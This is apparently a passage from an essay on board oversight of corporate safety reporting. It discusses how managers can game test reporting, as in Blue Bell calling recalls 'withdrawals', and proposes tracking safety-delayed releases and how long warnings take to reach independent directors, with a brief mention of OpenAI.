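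A reporting rule can also change what people measure. If a failed test goes straight to a director, managers may run fewer tests, make them easier, or call a failure something else, as Blue Bell's staff called recalls "withdrawals". The committee can limit this by approving the list of tests in advance and asking why any did not take place. An outside reviewer who can see the raw results would help more, though one whom managers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient.

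A judge looking only for good faith would not require most of this. Directors who want to know whether their reporting system does any good could track two figures that are fairly hard to manipulate. One is the number of releases the company delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a safety report. The other is the time each warning took to get from the first person who saw it to the first director who did not work for the company. OpenAI has not published the second figure for the Medicare breach.
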